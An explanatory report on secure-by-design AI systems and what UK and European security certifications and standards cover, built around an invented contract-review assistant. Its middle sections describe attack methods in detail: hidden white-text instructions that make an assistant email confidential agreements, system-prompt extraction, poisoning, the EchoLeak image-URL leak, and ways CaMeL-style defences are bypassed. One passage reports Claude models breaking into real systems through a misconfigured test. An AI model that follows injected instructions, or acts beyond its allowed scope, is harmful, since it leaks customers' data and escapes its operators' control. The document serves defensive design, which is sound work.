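# Secure-by-design AI systems and their certification under Cyber Essentials Plus and ISO/IEC 27001:2022

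## The parts of an AI deployment and the kinds of assurance about it

An AI system is a working product built around a machine-learning model. It includes the model, the prompts and data that go into it, the surrounding code, any connected tools, and the infrastructure they run on. The system is secure by design if its maker has treated security as a requirement from the first design decision through to disposal, and has taken responsibility for securing the system instead of leaving that to users.

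A customer can rarely check this from outside, so many customers ask their suppliers for certificates. Two are prominent in the United Kingdom. Cyber Essentials Plus is the higher level of a government-backed scheme that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed to protect against common internet attacks. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports that assessors' firms issued 11,950 Plus certificates between April 2024 and March 2025. The other certificate attests to ISO/IEC 27001:2022, an international standard for managing information security. Neither is specific to AI or limited to software companies. When the holder sells an AI product, how useful the certificate is to a customer depends on which parts of the product the assessor examined and which attacks the examination could have revealed.

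### An invented contract-review firm

The running example is an invented firm of 60 people with 60 laptops. It sells an assistant that reviews contracts: a customer's lawyers upload their agreements and ask, for instance, which of them renew automatically next quarter. The firm did not build the language model that produces the answers. It rents one from a supplier through an API (application programming interface), a channel by which one program calls another. Its deployment has six parts:

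- the laptops, and the accounts with which staff reach their email, the source code and the cloud provider's control panel
- four virtual servers, rented from a cloud provider, on which the firm's own software runs
- the retrieval and prompt code, which is the software the firm wrote itself
- the rented model, which runs on the supplier's machines and of which the firm holds no copy
- the customers' documents, stored where the assistant can search them
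- the email tool, with which the assistant can send messages

A lawyer's question passes through most of these parts. The retrieval code searches the customer's documents for relevant passages. The prompt code joins those passages to the question and to the system prompt, which contains the firm's standing instructions for the model, and sends everything to the supplier as one text. The model returns an answer. If the answer includes a request to send an email, the firm's code sends the email and passes the result back to the model, which may then request another step. Engineers call the search-then-answer arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, and they call software that loops between a model and its tools an agent.

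### Attacks on ordinary IT

Attackers typically get into the laptops and accounts with a stolen login. An employee types a password into a fake sign-in page, and the attacker signs in as that employee. On the cloud servers, attackers typically exploit missing updates by scanning the internet for machines that run software with a known flaw, often one that the software's maker has already fixed. Both attacks work equally well against a company with no AI. Most cyber attacks are of this basic sort, which the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* compares to "a thief trying your front door to see if it's unlocked".

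An ordinary break-in can still do damage that is particular to AI. Someone with an administrator's login could rewrite the system prompt as well as copy every contract. The supplier has to guard the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it can do, because anyone who copies them has the model. The contract-review firm cannot protect weights it never holds, but a theft would still affect the firm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI for the US standards agency NIST, points out that knowledge of a model's weights and architecture allows more powerful attacks on the systems that use it.

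### Attacks through the model's behaviour

A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. The firm's system prompt, the lawyer's question and the text of a contract all arrive as one sequence of words, and nothing reliably marks which are commands and which are data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this fact. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

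Prompt injection exploits the shared channel with text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, someone with a customer account might type a message that overrides the firm's standing instructions, to make the assistant print its system prompt or reproduce passages it was only supposed to summarise. This can take little skill. Vassilev and colleagues report an experiment in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

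In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a document, web page or email that the model reads. The attacker doesn't need an account, only control over something that will reach the model, and the victim is often a user who asked an innocent question. A contract-review assistant is vulnerable because the other party to a negotiation writes many of the documents the assistant processes and has a motive to manipulate it. The instructions can be invisible to a person, such as white text on a white page.

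Because the assistant can send email, an injected prompt can make it take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a model built into an email program that an injected prompt could direct to forward messages to an attacker's inbox. In the invented firm's case, a hidden line in a draft contract might direct the assistant to search for the customer's other agreements with similar suppliers and email the prices to an outside address. Every login in this attack is genuine, the servers have all their updates, the firm's code runs as its programmers intended, and the message leaves through a tool that the assistant has permission to use. An assessor who had inspected the laptops and servers that morning could have found nothing wrong with them. As of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that no available defence gave full protection, and they suggested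 that designers assume injection can succeed and limit the harm it can do.

Other attacks target the model's training, which the supplier carries out in this example. Data poisoning means putting malicious data into a training set to change how the model behaves. Developers of large models collect text from across the web, and some training sets are distributed as lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. A poisoned model can behave normally until a particular word or phrase appears in the prompt. The firm would receive such a model from the supplier without having handled the training data. The model is not trained on the contracts in the firm's document store, so a malicious contract there affects only the answers for which the retrieval code fetches it, and deleting it removes the problem.

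In training data extraction, an attacker prompts a model until it reproduces text that it memorised in training, which can include email addresses and phone numbers. The attack works better when the attacker already knows more of the passage. Researchers extracted fragments of New York Times articles from language models by giving them one sentence to continue. Customers' contracts are open to this attack only if somebody trains a model on them, so it matters to the firm whether its supplier's terms allow that.

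Attackers can also target the model itself by sending it many queries and studying the replies, a technique known as model extraction. It is much weaker than stealing the file of weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that it cannot produce an exact copy, though other researchers have used public APIs to recover some internal dimensions and one layer of commercial models.

### Standards, checks and certificates

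Assurance is evidence that lets one party rely on another's security without inspecting it personally. It starts from a written yardstick, usually a standard: a document that a recognised body has agreed and published. Some standards contain requirements, which the drafters mark with the word "shall", and others contain only guidance. The difference decides whether certification is possible at all. ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) makes the point about a standard on social responsibility: it has no requirements to audit against, so anyone who offers to certify an organisation to it is misrepresenting it. (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute.)

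A code of practice is a statement of good conduct, often voluntary and often issued by a government or trade body. It can look much like a standard. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has "shall" and "should" provisions, and "shall" marks a requirement, but nobody has to adopt the code. Codes can also become the basis for standards. The European standards body ETSI built on the UK code, published in January 2025, for a technical specification that April and then for the European Standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published that December.

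Methods of assessing an organisation against a set of requirements differ in how much they rely on its own word. In a self-assessment, the organisation answers questions about itself. The basic level of Cyber Essentials is a verified self-assessment, in which a board member or equivalent signs a declaration that the answers are true and a qualified outside assessor marks them, as described in *What is the role of Certification Bodies when certifying to Cyber Essentials?* (2025) by IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government. The assessor does not test the organisation's machines at this level. An audit goes further than a self-assessment because the auditor looks for evidence in documents, records and interviews that the organisation meets the requirements.

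In a test, someone operates the system itself and observes what happens. Scanning a laptop for missing updates is a test. So is a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming is a broader term for authorised adversarial testing, and for AI it means trying to make the model or the system around it misbehave. A test can reveal a fault that nobody in the organisation knew about, but only if the tester tries something that exposes it. A penetration tester instructed to test the four servers but not the assistant will not discover how a hostile contract could affect it.

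The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so strictly speaking, no company is "certified by ISO". The contract-review firm would hire a certification body, an independent company that audits it against ISO/IEC 27001 and issues the certificate.

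An accreditation body examines a certification body and formally confirms its "competence, impartiality and consistent operation", according to the international definition quoted in ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*. In the UK, the national accreditation body is UKAS. Accreditation is optional, and ISO cautions that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. However, a customer who receives an unaccredited certificate lacks that outside confirmation that the issuer was competent.

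For Cyber Essentials, IASME instead licenses the certification bodies. Its *Certification Body Security Requirements* (2026) require each body to hold Cyber Essentials itself, plus either an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from a UKAS-accredited body or a higher-level IASME certificate.

### What a certificate can cover

Security certificates can look alike on a supplier's website but cover different things. For a company that sells an AI system, a certificate may cover its IT controls, its management system or its product.

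IT controls are specific protective measures on machines and accounts. For example, an assessor can inspect the firm's 60 laptops to check whether they have the latest updates. The result holds for the day of the check and for the machines within the certificate's scope, which is the part of the organisation it covers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests hands-on whether an organisation has five technical controls in working order: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security update management.

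A management system is the set of policies, roles, decisions and reviews that an organisation uses to run part of its work. An auditor of the firm's management system would want to know whether anyone had identified hostile contracts as a risk, who decided what to do about it, and whether that person later checked that the measure worked. ISO/IEC 27001 certifies one kind of management system, the information security management system (ISMS), which an organisation uses to manage the security of its information. Two companies can hold the certificate even if they made different decisions about the same risk.

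Product certification covers the specific product a customer buys. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity certification framework* sets out three levels of assurance (basic, substantial and high), matched to the risk of the product's intended use. A product certified at the high level has passed the most demanding security tests. A meaningful assessment of the contract-review assistant would have to include giving it hostile contracts and observing what it did with the email tool.

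Certification bodies themselves distinguish between certifying a management system and certifying a product. Under the rules in *Management System Standard Certification*, clients of BSI, a large British certification body, may put the certification mark on their websites, vehicles and business cards, but "this mark shall not be used on products". If BSI had certified the invented firm's management system, the firm could advertise this on its home page but could not present the assistant as certified.

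EN 304 223 comes closest to covering the product itself, because its requirements concern AI models and systems. But a standard only sets requirements; it doesn't show that a product meets them. In January 2026, Wired-Gov reported that the companion specification for assessing conformity with EN 304 223 was still in development.

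## Design choices that limit what an attacker can do through an AI system

### Where secure by design came from

The current meaning of "secure by design" dates largely from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), a joint statement by ten agencies from seven countries, including the UK's NCSC. The agencies wanted software makers to take over security work that had fallen to their customers. In a post about the statement, CISA quoted the complaint in the US government's cybersecurity strategy that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks".

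The statement paired secure by design with secure by default, meaning that a product is safe as delivered. That October, CISA and a larger group of partners extended the advice to makers of AI models and systems, and expanded on three principles. Makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, so that a break-in at a customer counts as the maker's failure too. They should practise "radical transparency and accountability", which includes being open about flaws in their products. Their executives should lead the effort, since they decide whether a release waits for a fix.

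In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post for CISA, Lai and Spring describe AI as "a type of software system" and apply the same duties to it as to other software. The maker has to treat customers' security as a core business requirement, and the product should need little or no configuration to be safe. In November 2023, CISA and the NCSC issued joint guidelines for AI development based on these principles, with the backing of 23 cyber security organisations. In EN 304 223, ETSI likewise lists security, functionality and performance as things to design for.

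For the contract-review firm, secure by default would mean giving new customers the assistant with its email tool switched off or limited to colleagues' addresses. A warning in the manual about hostile contracts would leave customers to protect themselves.

### Why prompt injection may never have a complete fix

Good design can sometimes remove a whole class of flaw, as parameterised queries did with SQL injection. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database engine treats that text as data, whatever it contains.

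The name "prompt injection" comes from a comparison with this flaw. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the NCSC, David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database engine can process commands and values separately, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise some instructions, mark which passages are data, or scan for attacks. In David C's view, these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, also knows of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one category of text while safely applying them to another.

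David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will stay confusable, so designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

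Newer models resist injection much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test cases containing attacks against each of five models with no protective design around them. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and never against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. However, these were stock attacks, and a real attacker can revise a failed attempt. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because large-scale testing with attacks that adapt to the target has succeeded against every frontier model tried. A better model therefore makes successful injections rarer but does not eliminate them, so the firm still has to decide what one could do.

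### Design steps, from the threat model to the logs

The first step is a threat model, an account of who might attack the system, how they could reach it and what they would gain. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) works through one for an email and calendar assistant. The user has nothing to gain from attacking the assistant, since it can access only what the user already can. An outsider might want it to leak confidential information, send messages in the user's name, or delete a message before the user sees it. To estimate the damage, David C advises designers to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. By that test, an assistant with unrestricted search and email lets the author of any uploaded contract search all the customer's files and send them out.

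The firm should then ask whether it needs a model at all. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), asks public bodies whether they have formally recorded their decision to proceed with AI. It is also worth asking whether each function within a product needs a model. For example, to remind lawyers about renewals, a model could read each contract once and return a date. Ordinary code could check that the answer is only a date, and a scheduled program could send the reminders. No wording in a contract could then make that program write to somebody new.

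Where a model is necessary, least privilege means giving it only the tools and data that the task requires. The firm's search code should run with the permissions of the lawyer who asked, so that one customer's question can never retrieve another customer's documents. This is not enough, because the lawyer may have access to hundreds of agreements that the other party to the agreement under review would like to read. David C recommends a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. A supplier has no right to search the customer's files or send email from the customer's account, so the model shouldn't be able to do either while it is reading the supplier's draft.

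The next step is to ensure that untrusted text an agent has taken in cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from this principle and describe six patterns that apply it, each of which reduces the agent's flexibility differently.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's own message |
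| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a constrained answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text and returns results that the privileged model cannot see | Corrupt those results |
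| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program that calls the tools and the quarantined models | Corrupt data passing through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a request | Affect the request, but not the later wording of the reply |

Map-reduce suits many of the contract-review firm's services. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that must find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. In a naive version, instructions in one malicious file could cause the assistant to collect other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a fresh copy of the model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice, so the worst a malicious file can cause is its own inclusion in the email. A lawyer's question about which agreements renew next quarter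 has the same form, and a hostile contract could falsify only its own renewal date.

Ordinary code outside the model should check each action before it happens. For example, it can block an email to any address that the lawyer did not supply, whatever the model outputs. Such a rule gives the same result every time, which no instruction in the system prompt can guarantee. Marking external text as external also helps lower the odds of a successful injection. David C is much more sceptical of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

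A person can give final approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests three tiers: reading needs only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment need a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and external emails or payments need full checks and multi-factor approval. The tiers are meant to limit approval requests, since people who get too many approve them without reading. Even a careful reader can miss an attack, because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, an injected prompt could hide stolen data in an email as non-printing characters that the person approving it would not see.

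Finally, the system needs logs that can reveal an attack in progress. David C suggests recording tool use, API calls and potentially the model's full input and output. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack. Recording full input and output would put confidential contract text in the firm's logs, which would then need protection too.

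### How CaMeL separates plans from documents

The best-known system to combine several of these steps is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025. It uses the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on where each piece of data came from. Suppose a lawyer uploads a supplier's draft and asks the assistant to summarise the termination terms and email the summary to her colleague Priya. A privileged model sees the lawyer's request, but not the draft, and writes a short program:

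```
draft     = read_document("uploaded draft")
summary   = quarantined_model("Summarise the termination terms", draft)
colleague = address_book("Priya")
send_email(to=colleague, body=summary)
```

A conventional software interpreter then runs the program line by line. At the second line, it passes the draft to a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the summary in a variable, and the privileged model never reads its contents. The interpreter also labels every value with its origin and who may read it, and a value computed from several others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. One policy might allow an email only if every recipient may read all the data used to write it.

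This arrangement protects control flow (which actions happen and in what order), while the labels and policies protect data flow (what information goes into those actions). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how much each contributes on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 required an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Fixing the program in advance generally defeats these attacks. In the other 47, the legitimate program could also serve the attacker, for example because it already included a payment, so the defence depends on controlling the data.

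### A contract with hidden instructions

Suppose the supplier's draft contains the hidden instruction described earlier, a line in white text directing the assistant to email the customer's other supplier agreements to an outside address.

In a naive design, a single model reads everything and can call both tools at any point. The firm's code sends it the lawyer's request and the text of the draft, including the white line. The model returns a request to search for other supplier agreements, and the code runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model then returns a request to email them to the outside address, and the code sends the email. Finally, the model summarises the termination terms and sends the summary to Priya. The lawyer sees the result she asked for, and the theft goes unnoticed unless somebody reads the log of sent mail.

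Under the constrained design, the white line reaches only the quarantined model. The model may well follow it and output a request for other agreements, but the interpreter treats that output as text for an email body. The program has no step that searches the customer's files, and the recipient comes from the lawyer's request. The attacker can still spoil the summary, which might omit an unfavourable clause or contain a sentence urging Priya to forward the other agreements herself. Tallam and Miller identify the last possibility as a gap in CaMeL, which checks what goes into tools but not what people read, and they recommend a separate scan of the output.

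A request from the lawyer to answer the supplier using the customer's earlier agreements would be harder to protect. The program would have to search those agreements and write to the supplier anyway, so the attacker would not need to add any step. The quarantined model would process the hostile draft and the confidential agreements together, and could include prices in the reply. The firm then depends on the policy, under which the interpreter blocks the reply or asks the lawyer, because the reply derives from documents that the supplier may not read. The interpreter would also block an innocent reply drawn from the same documents.

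In 2025, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers at Aim Security named EchoLeak, showed that the naive case is realistic. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions, which the employee did not have to click on. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, its retrieval system could fetch the email along with internal files and give them all to the model. The instructions made the model put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then loaded that address automatically, as it would to display an image, which sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

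Copilot only had to display an answer for this to work, not send an email. The contract-review firm could remove its email tool and still have the same weakness if its web page loaded images from any address the model wrote. The firm should therefore treat the display as a tool in its threat model, and its code should strip links and images that point outside a short list of approved sites.

### Gaps in the separation

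An attacker can still influence which part of a plan runs, even when the plan is fixed in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner had to write programs with many branches, such as one for handling a cookie notice. The researchers then placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to a site of the attacker's choosing. They call this branch steering. Similarly, if a program alerts the customer's lawyers only when an indemnity is unlimited, text in the contract could prevent the alert by causing the quarantined model to report that the indemnity is capped.

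The separation can also fail between agents that are each secure alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database contained a planted instruction, which the first agent and the coordinator handled as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and having the interpreter keep outside data out of the instruction channel. The contract-review firm would face the same problem if it moved its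 email tool into a separate agent.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in CaMeL's labelling. One occurs when a program changes a variable only under a secret condition, such as a low bank balance. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL does not label the variable as secret. In response, they built an agent, Randori, on a small programming language whose protections they proved correct with a computer-checked proof. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL evaluates its policies one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule about a whole run, such as requiring the assistant to eventually report every email it has blocked.

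Some attacks can get past any control based on the origin of data. In two of 1,296 attacked runs, Randori made a payment to the attacker. Both times, the user had asked it to pay according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A lawyer who tells the contract assistant to do whatever the supplier's covering letter asks also leaves the decision to the contents of a document. The firm's only safe responses are to refuse or to show her the specific actions before the assistant takes them.

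### The cost in usefulness

An obvious objection to these designs is that they stop agents from acting on unexpected things they read, which is why people buy agents. The measured losses in task completion are considerable, though they vary with the set-up. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's original completion rate on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 but let some attacks through. A competitor's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 66.7% of the runs with its policies switched off and 37.5% with them on. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that most of the loss there came from the data policies and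 not from the fixed plan.

CaMeL also requires more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task. A firm that pays its model supplier by the token would pay nearly three times as much for a typical request.

AgentDojo may overstate how well fixed plans work. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) found that only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or policy midway. Real work contains many more surprises, such as a missing file or a tool that has changed since the planner last used it. When a coding agent starts debugging, it cannot predict which files it will have to open. Foerster and colleagues' computer-use agent, which had to anticipate every screen, kept at most 57% of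 the performance of the leading models.

One reply is that the comparison is unfair to the secure designs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, acknowledge losses of up to 30% in task completion on AgentDojo, but point out that companies rarely let an undefended agent act alone. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read. A system that tracks where data came from needs to ask only when an action breaks a policy. On AgentDojo, even a basic version cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks.

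Kolluri and colleagues reduced it further with an agent that takes the policies into account when it plans and can ask the user to vouch for a document instead of for each action. If a trusted email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. This would suit the contract firm's uploads poorly, because a lawyer who vouched for a draft would also be vouching for the white text she can't see in it.

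The loss in task completion also appears to be shrinking as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured it on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks with CaMeL's data policies turned off. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Adding protection between agents lowered it for those two by less than one further point. In their security tests, using CaMeL on each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and adding the protection between agents cut it to zero. Randori, with its policies always on, completed 75% of its banking runs with GPT-5.2, about the same as CaMeL without policies.

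The strength of the objection depends on the product. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for particular applications instead. Xiang and colleagues want to keep the general agent and let it revise its plans, with a second model judging each revision from a narrow, structured description that excludes any raw text an attacker could have written. They leave open how to do this securely. The contract-review firm can avoid the problem for most of its work, because the assistant can summarise a contract or list renewal dates without the contract's text determining what it does next. The firm would lose some convenience on requests that combine confidential files with outside recipients, but a lawyer would probably want to read those emails before they are sent anyway.

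## Security duties from training data to disposal

EN 304 223, the European Standard for AI security, sets duties for risks at other points in an AI system's life, which containing a hostile contract does not address. Somebody may tamper with a model before the firm rents it, or customers' files may remain on a server after the product has closed.

### From the 2023 guidelines to a European Standard

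The standard derives from joint guidelines that the NCSC and CISA issued in November 2023. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) based a draft code of practice on them and published it in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, along with a plan to take the code to an international standards body. According to the UK government, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, though consultation respondents are self-selected. DSIT then added a principle on disposal and a role for whoever controls the data, and released the finished code in January 2025. Respondents had also asked for help applying the code, so DSIT commissioned an implementation guide.

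ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. To become a European Standard, the text then had to pass a formal approval procedure, which ran from 8 September to 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

That deadline applied only to the standards bodies. EN 304 223 and the UK code are both voluntary, although a customer can make either binding by writing it into a contract. The government still expects companies to follow its code. DSIT's *Cyber security codes of practice* sets out four layers. Every organisation that relies on digital services should aim for Cyber Essentials and follow a code on governance. Every technology provider should also follow the code on software security, and providers whose products include AI should add the AI code. All four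 layers would apply to the contract-review firm.

The UK code is slightly behind the ETSI standard based on it. On the web page accompanying the code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), DSIT promised to update the text to mirror ETSI's. In January 2026, the trade body techUK said in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that it expected this to happen soon. DSIT's page lists no update since the code was published on 31 January 2025. The contents list of DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), from September, doesn't mention a revised code either, though that is weaker evidence.

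The delay makes little practical difference because the provisions in the two texts are worded almost identically. ETSI mainly changed the definitions. It extended one role to cover ongoing system maintenance and added notes on how the roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act.

### Who has to do what

ETSI divides an AI system's life into five phases and assigns 13 principles to them: four for secure design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for end of life. Each principle contains numbered provisions. Provision 5.2.2-3, for instance, is the third provision under the second principle (securing the infrastructure) of the development phase, which is numbered 5.2.

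Of the 72 provisions, counting sub-provisions, 49 are requirements ("shall") and 23 are recommendations ("should"). An organisation can conform without following the recommendations. Both provisions on disposal are requirements, but three of the four on monitoring are recommendations.

Most provisions name the party responsible. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a System Operator deploys and maintains it. A Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data the system uses. An organisation can have several roles or share a role with other organisations.

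The contract-review firm is a Developer because it built a system around a model, even though it did not train the model. It is also the System Operator because it runs that system for its customers. The model supplier is the Developer of the model. Each customer is a Data Custodian for its own contracts because it decides which lawyers may see them. The firm is also a Data Custodian for those contracts because its software enforces the customers' decisions. The lawyers are End-users, to whom the other parties owe information and support.

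The table assigns the main technical duties on that reading.

| Duty | Wording | Model supplier | Contract-review firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of assets | shall | Weights, training data, training code | Prompts, retrieval code, document store, tool logins |
| Protect APIs offered to outsiders | shall | The API it rents out | Only if it gives customers an API |
| Separate development from live service | shall | Training and tuning | Work on prompts and retrieval code |
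| Re-run evaluations on released models | shall | Any outside model it builds on | The rented model |
| Publish hashes of model components | shall | Any model files it releases | None, as it releases no model |
| Document public training data | shall | All such data | None, unless it trains a model |
| Log changes to system prompts | should | Instructions it adds to the model itself | Its own system prompt |
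| Retest after a major update | should | Each new model | Each new model or major change to the assistant |
| Analyse logs | should | Only for the service it operates | Searches, tool calls and emails |
| Delete data securely at closure | shall | Data and settings of a retired model | Documents, search index and settings |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Provisions that apply to "Developers" do not specify how a company that makes a model and a company that builds on it should split the work. The firm therefore needs a contract that covers matters such as how much notice the supplier gives before withdrawing a model.

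Provision 5.1.3-2 also requires a Developer who cannot resolve a threat to tell the System Operator, who has to tell End-users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so the supplier should tell the firm how far its model resists injection, and the firm should tell lawyers that a hostile draft could distort a summary. The firm still has to limit the harm through its own design. A separate provision requires it to give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which would include the email account.

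### Assets, interfaces and separate environments

EN 304 223 does not list the evidence that would satisfy each provision. The companion specification on assessment was still in production in June 2026, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Until it is published, assessors must infer from each provision's purpose what evidence would show that an organisation meets it.

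The inventory has to include assets and the connections between them. A list of laptops and servers would leave out most of what makes the contract-review firm's assistant work. The inventory should also record the exact version of the rented model, the current system prompt, the index through which the assistant searches documents, and the login that lets it send email. An assessor could check the list by picking an entry and finding the asset, then picking something in the cloud account and looking for its entry. The second check is more revealing because it can find assets missing from the list, such as a forgotten test server with a copy of customers' contracts.

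An inventory also helps with recovery. ETSI requires System Operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and recommends that they be able to restore a "known good state". Suppose an intruder rewrites the firm's system prompt on Monday and nobody notices until Friday. Restoring Thursday's backup would bring back the intruder's prompt. The firm needs earlier copies of the prompt, the code and the search index, and a way to tell which predate the intrusion. The best evidence that it can recover is a dated record of a rehearsal in which staff rebuilt the assistant from those copies and confirmed that it gave the expected answers. The firm cannot restore the model, so it also depends on the supplier keeping the older version available.

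A Developer that offers an API to outsiders has to apply controls against attacks made through it. ETSI gives the example of limiting how fast a customer can query the model, which slows reverse engineering. An assessor can test this by sending requests faster than the limit allows and checking that the service refuses the excess. Passing that test does not show that the limit is low enough. At 60 requests a minute, an attacker could still send 86,400 a day from one account, and more from several. A supplier concerned about model extraction therefore also needs to watch for unusual patterns over days or weeks. Rate limits do very little against indirect prompt injection, which may need only one document.

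Provision 5.2.2-3 requires Developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate. Non-public training data may exist only in the training and development environments. For the firm, this would mean that a programmer testing a new prompt works with invented contracts and an email tool that doesn't deliver messages. If the test version shared a login with the live one, a mistake in an experiment could send a real customer's terms to a supplier.

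A network diagram is poor evidence of separation because it shows only the intended design. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described security tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An assessor should therefore try to reach the internet and the live service from inside the test environment, and repeat the attempt after any change to the network.

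### Models and training data from outside

The contract-review firm relies on a model that it cannot inspect. ETSI requires it to carry out due diligence on the supplier and recommends that it ensure the supplier follows the standard. A firm of 60 people has little power to hold a large AI company to the standard, but it can read the supplier's security documents, ask what happens to the contracts it sends, and choose another supplier if the answers are poor. If it uses a model that is not well documented or secured, it has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls to reduce it, and share the documentation with End-users.

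Provision 5.2.3-3 also requires the firm, like the supplier, to repeat evaluations on any released model it plans to use, but does not specify which evaluations. Repeating a supplier's published benchmark would show whether the rented model performs as advertised, but the score might have little to do with contracts.

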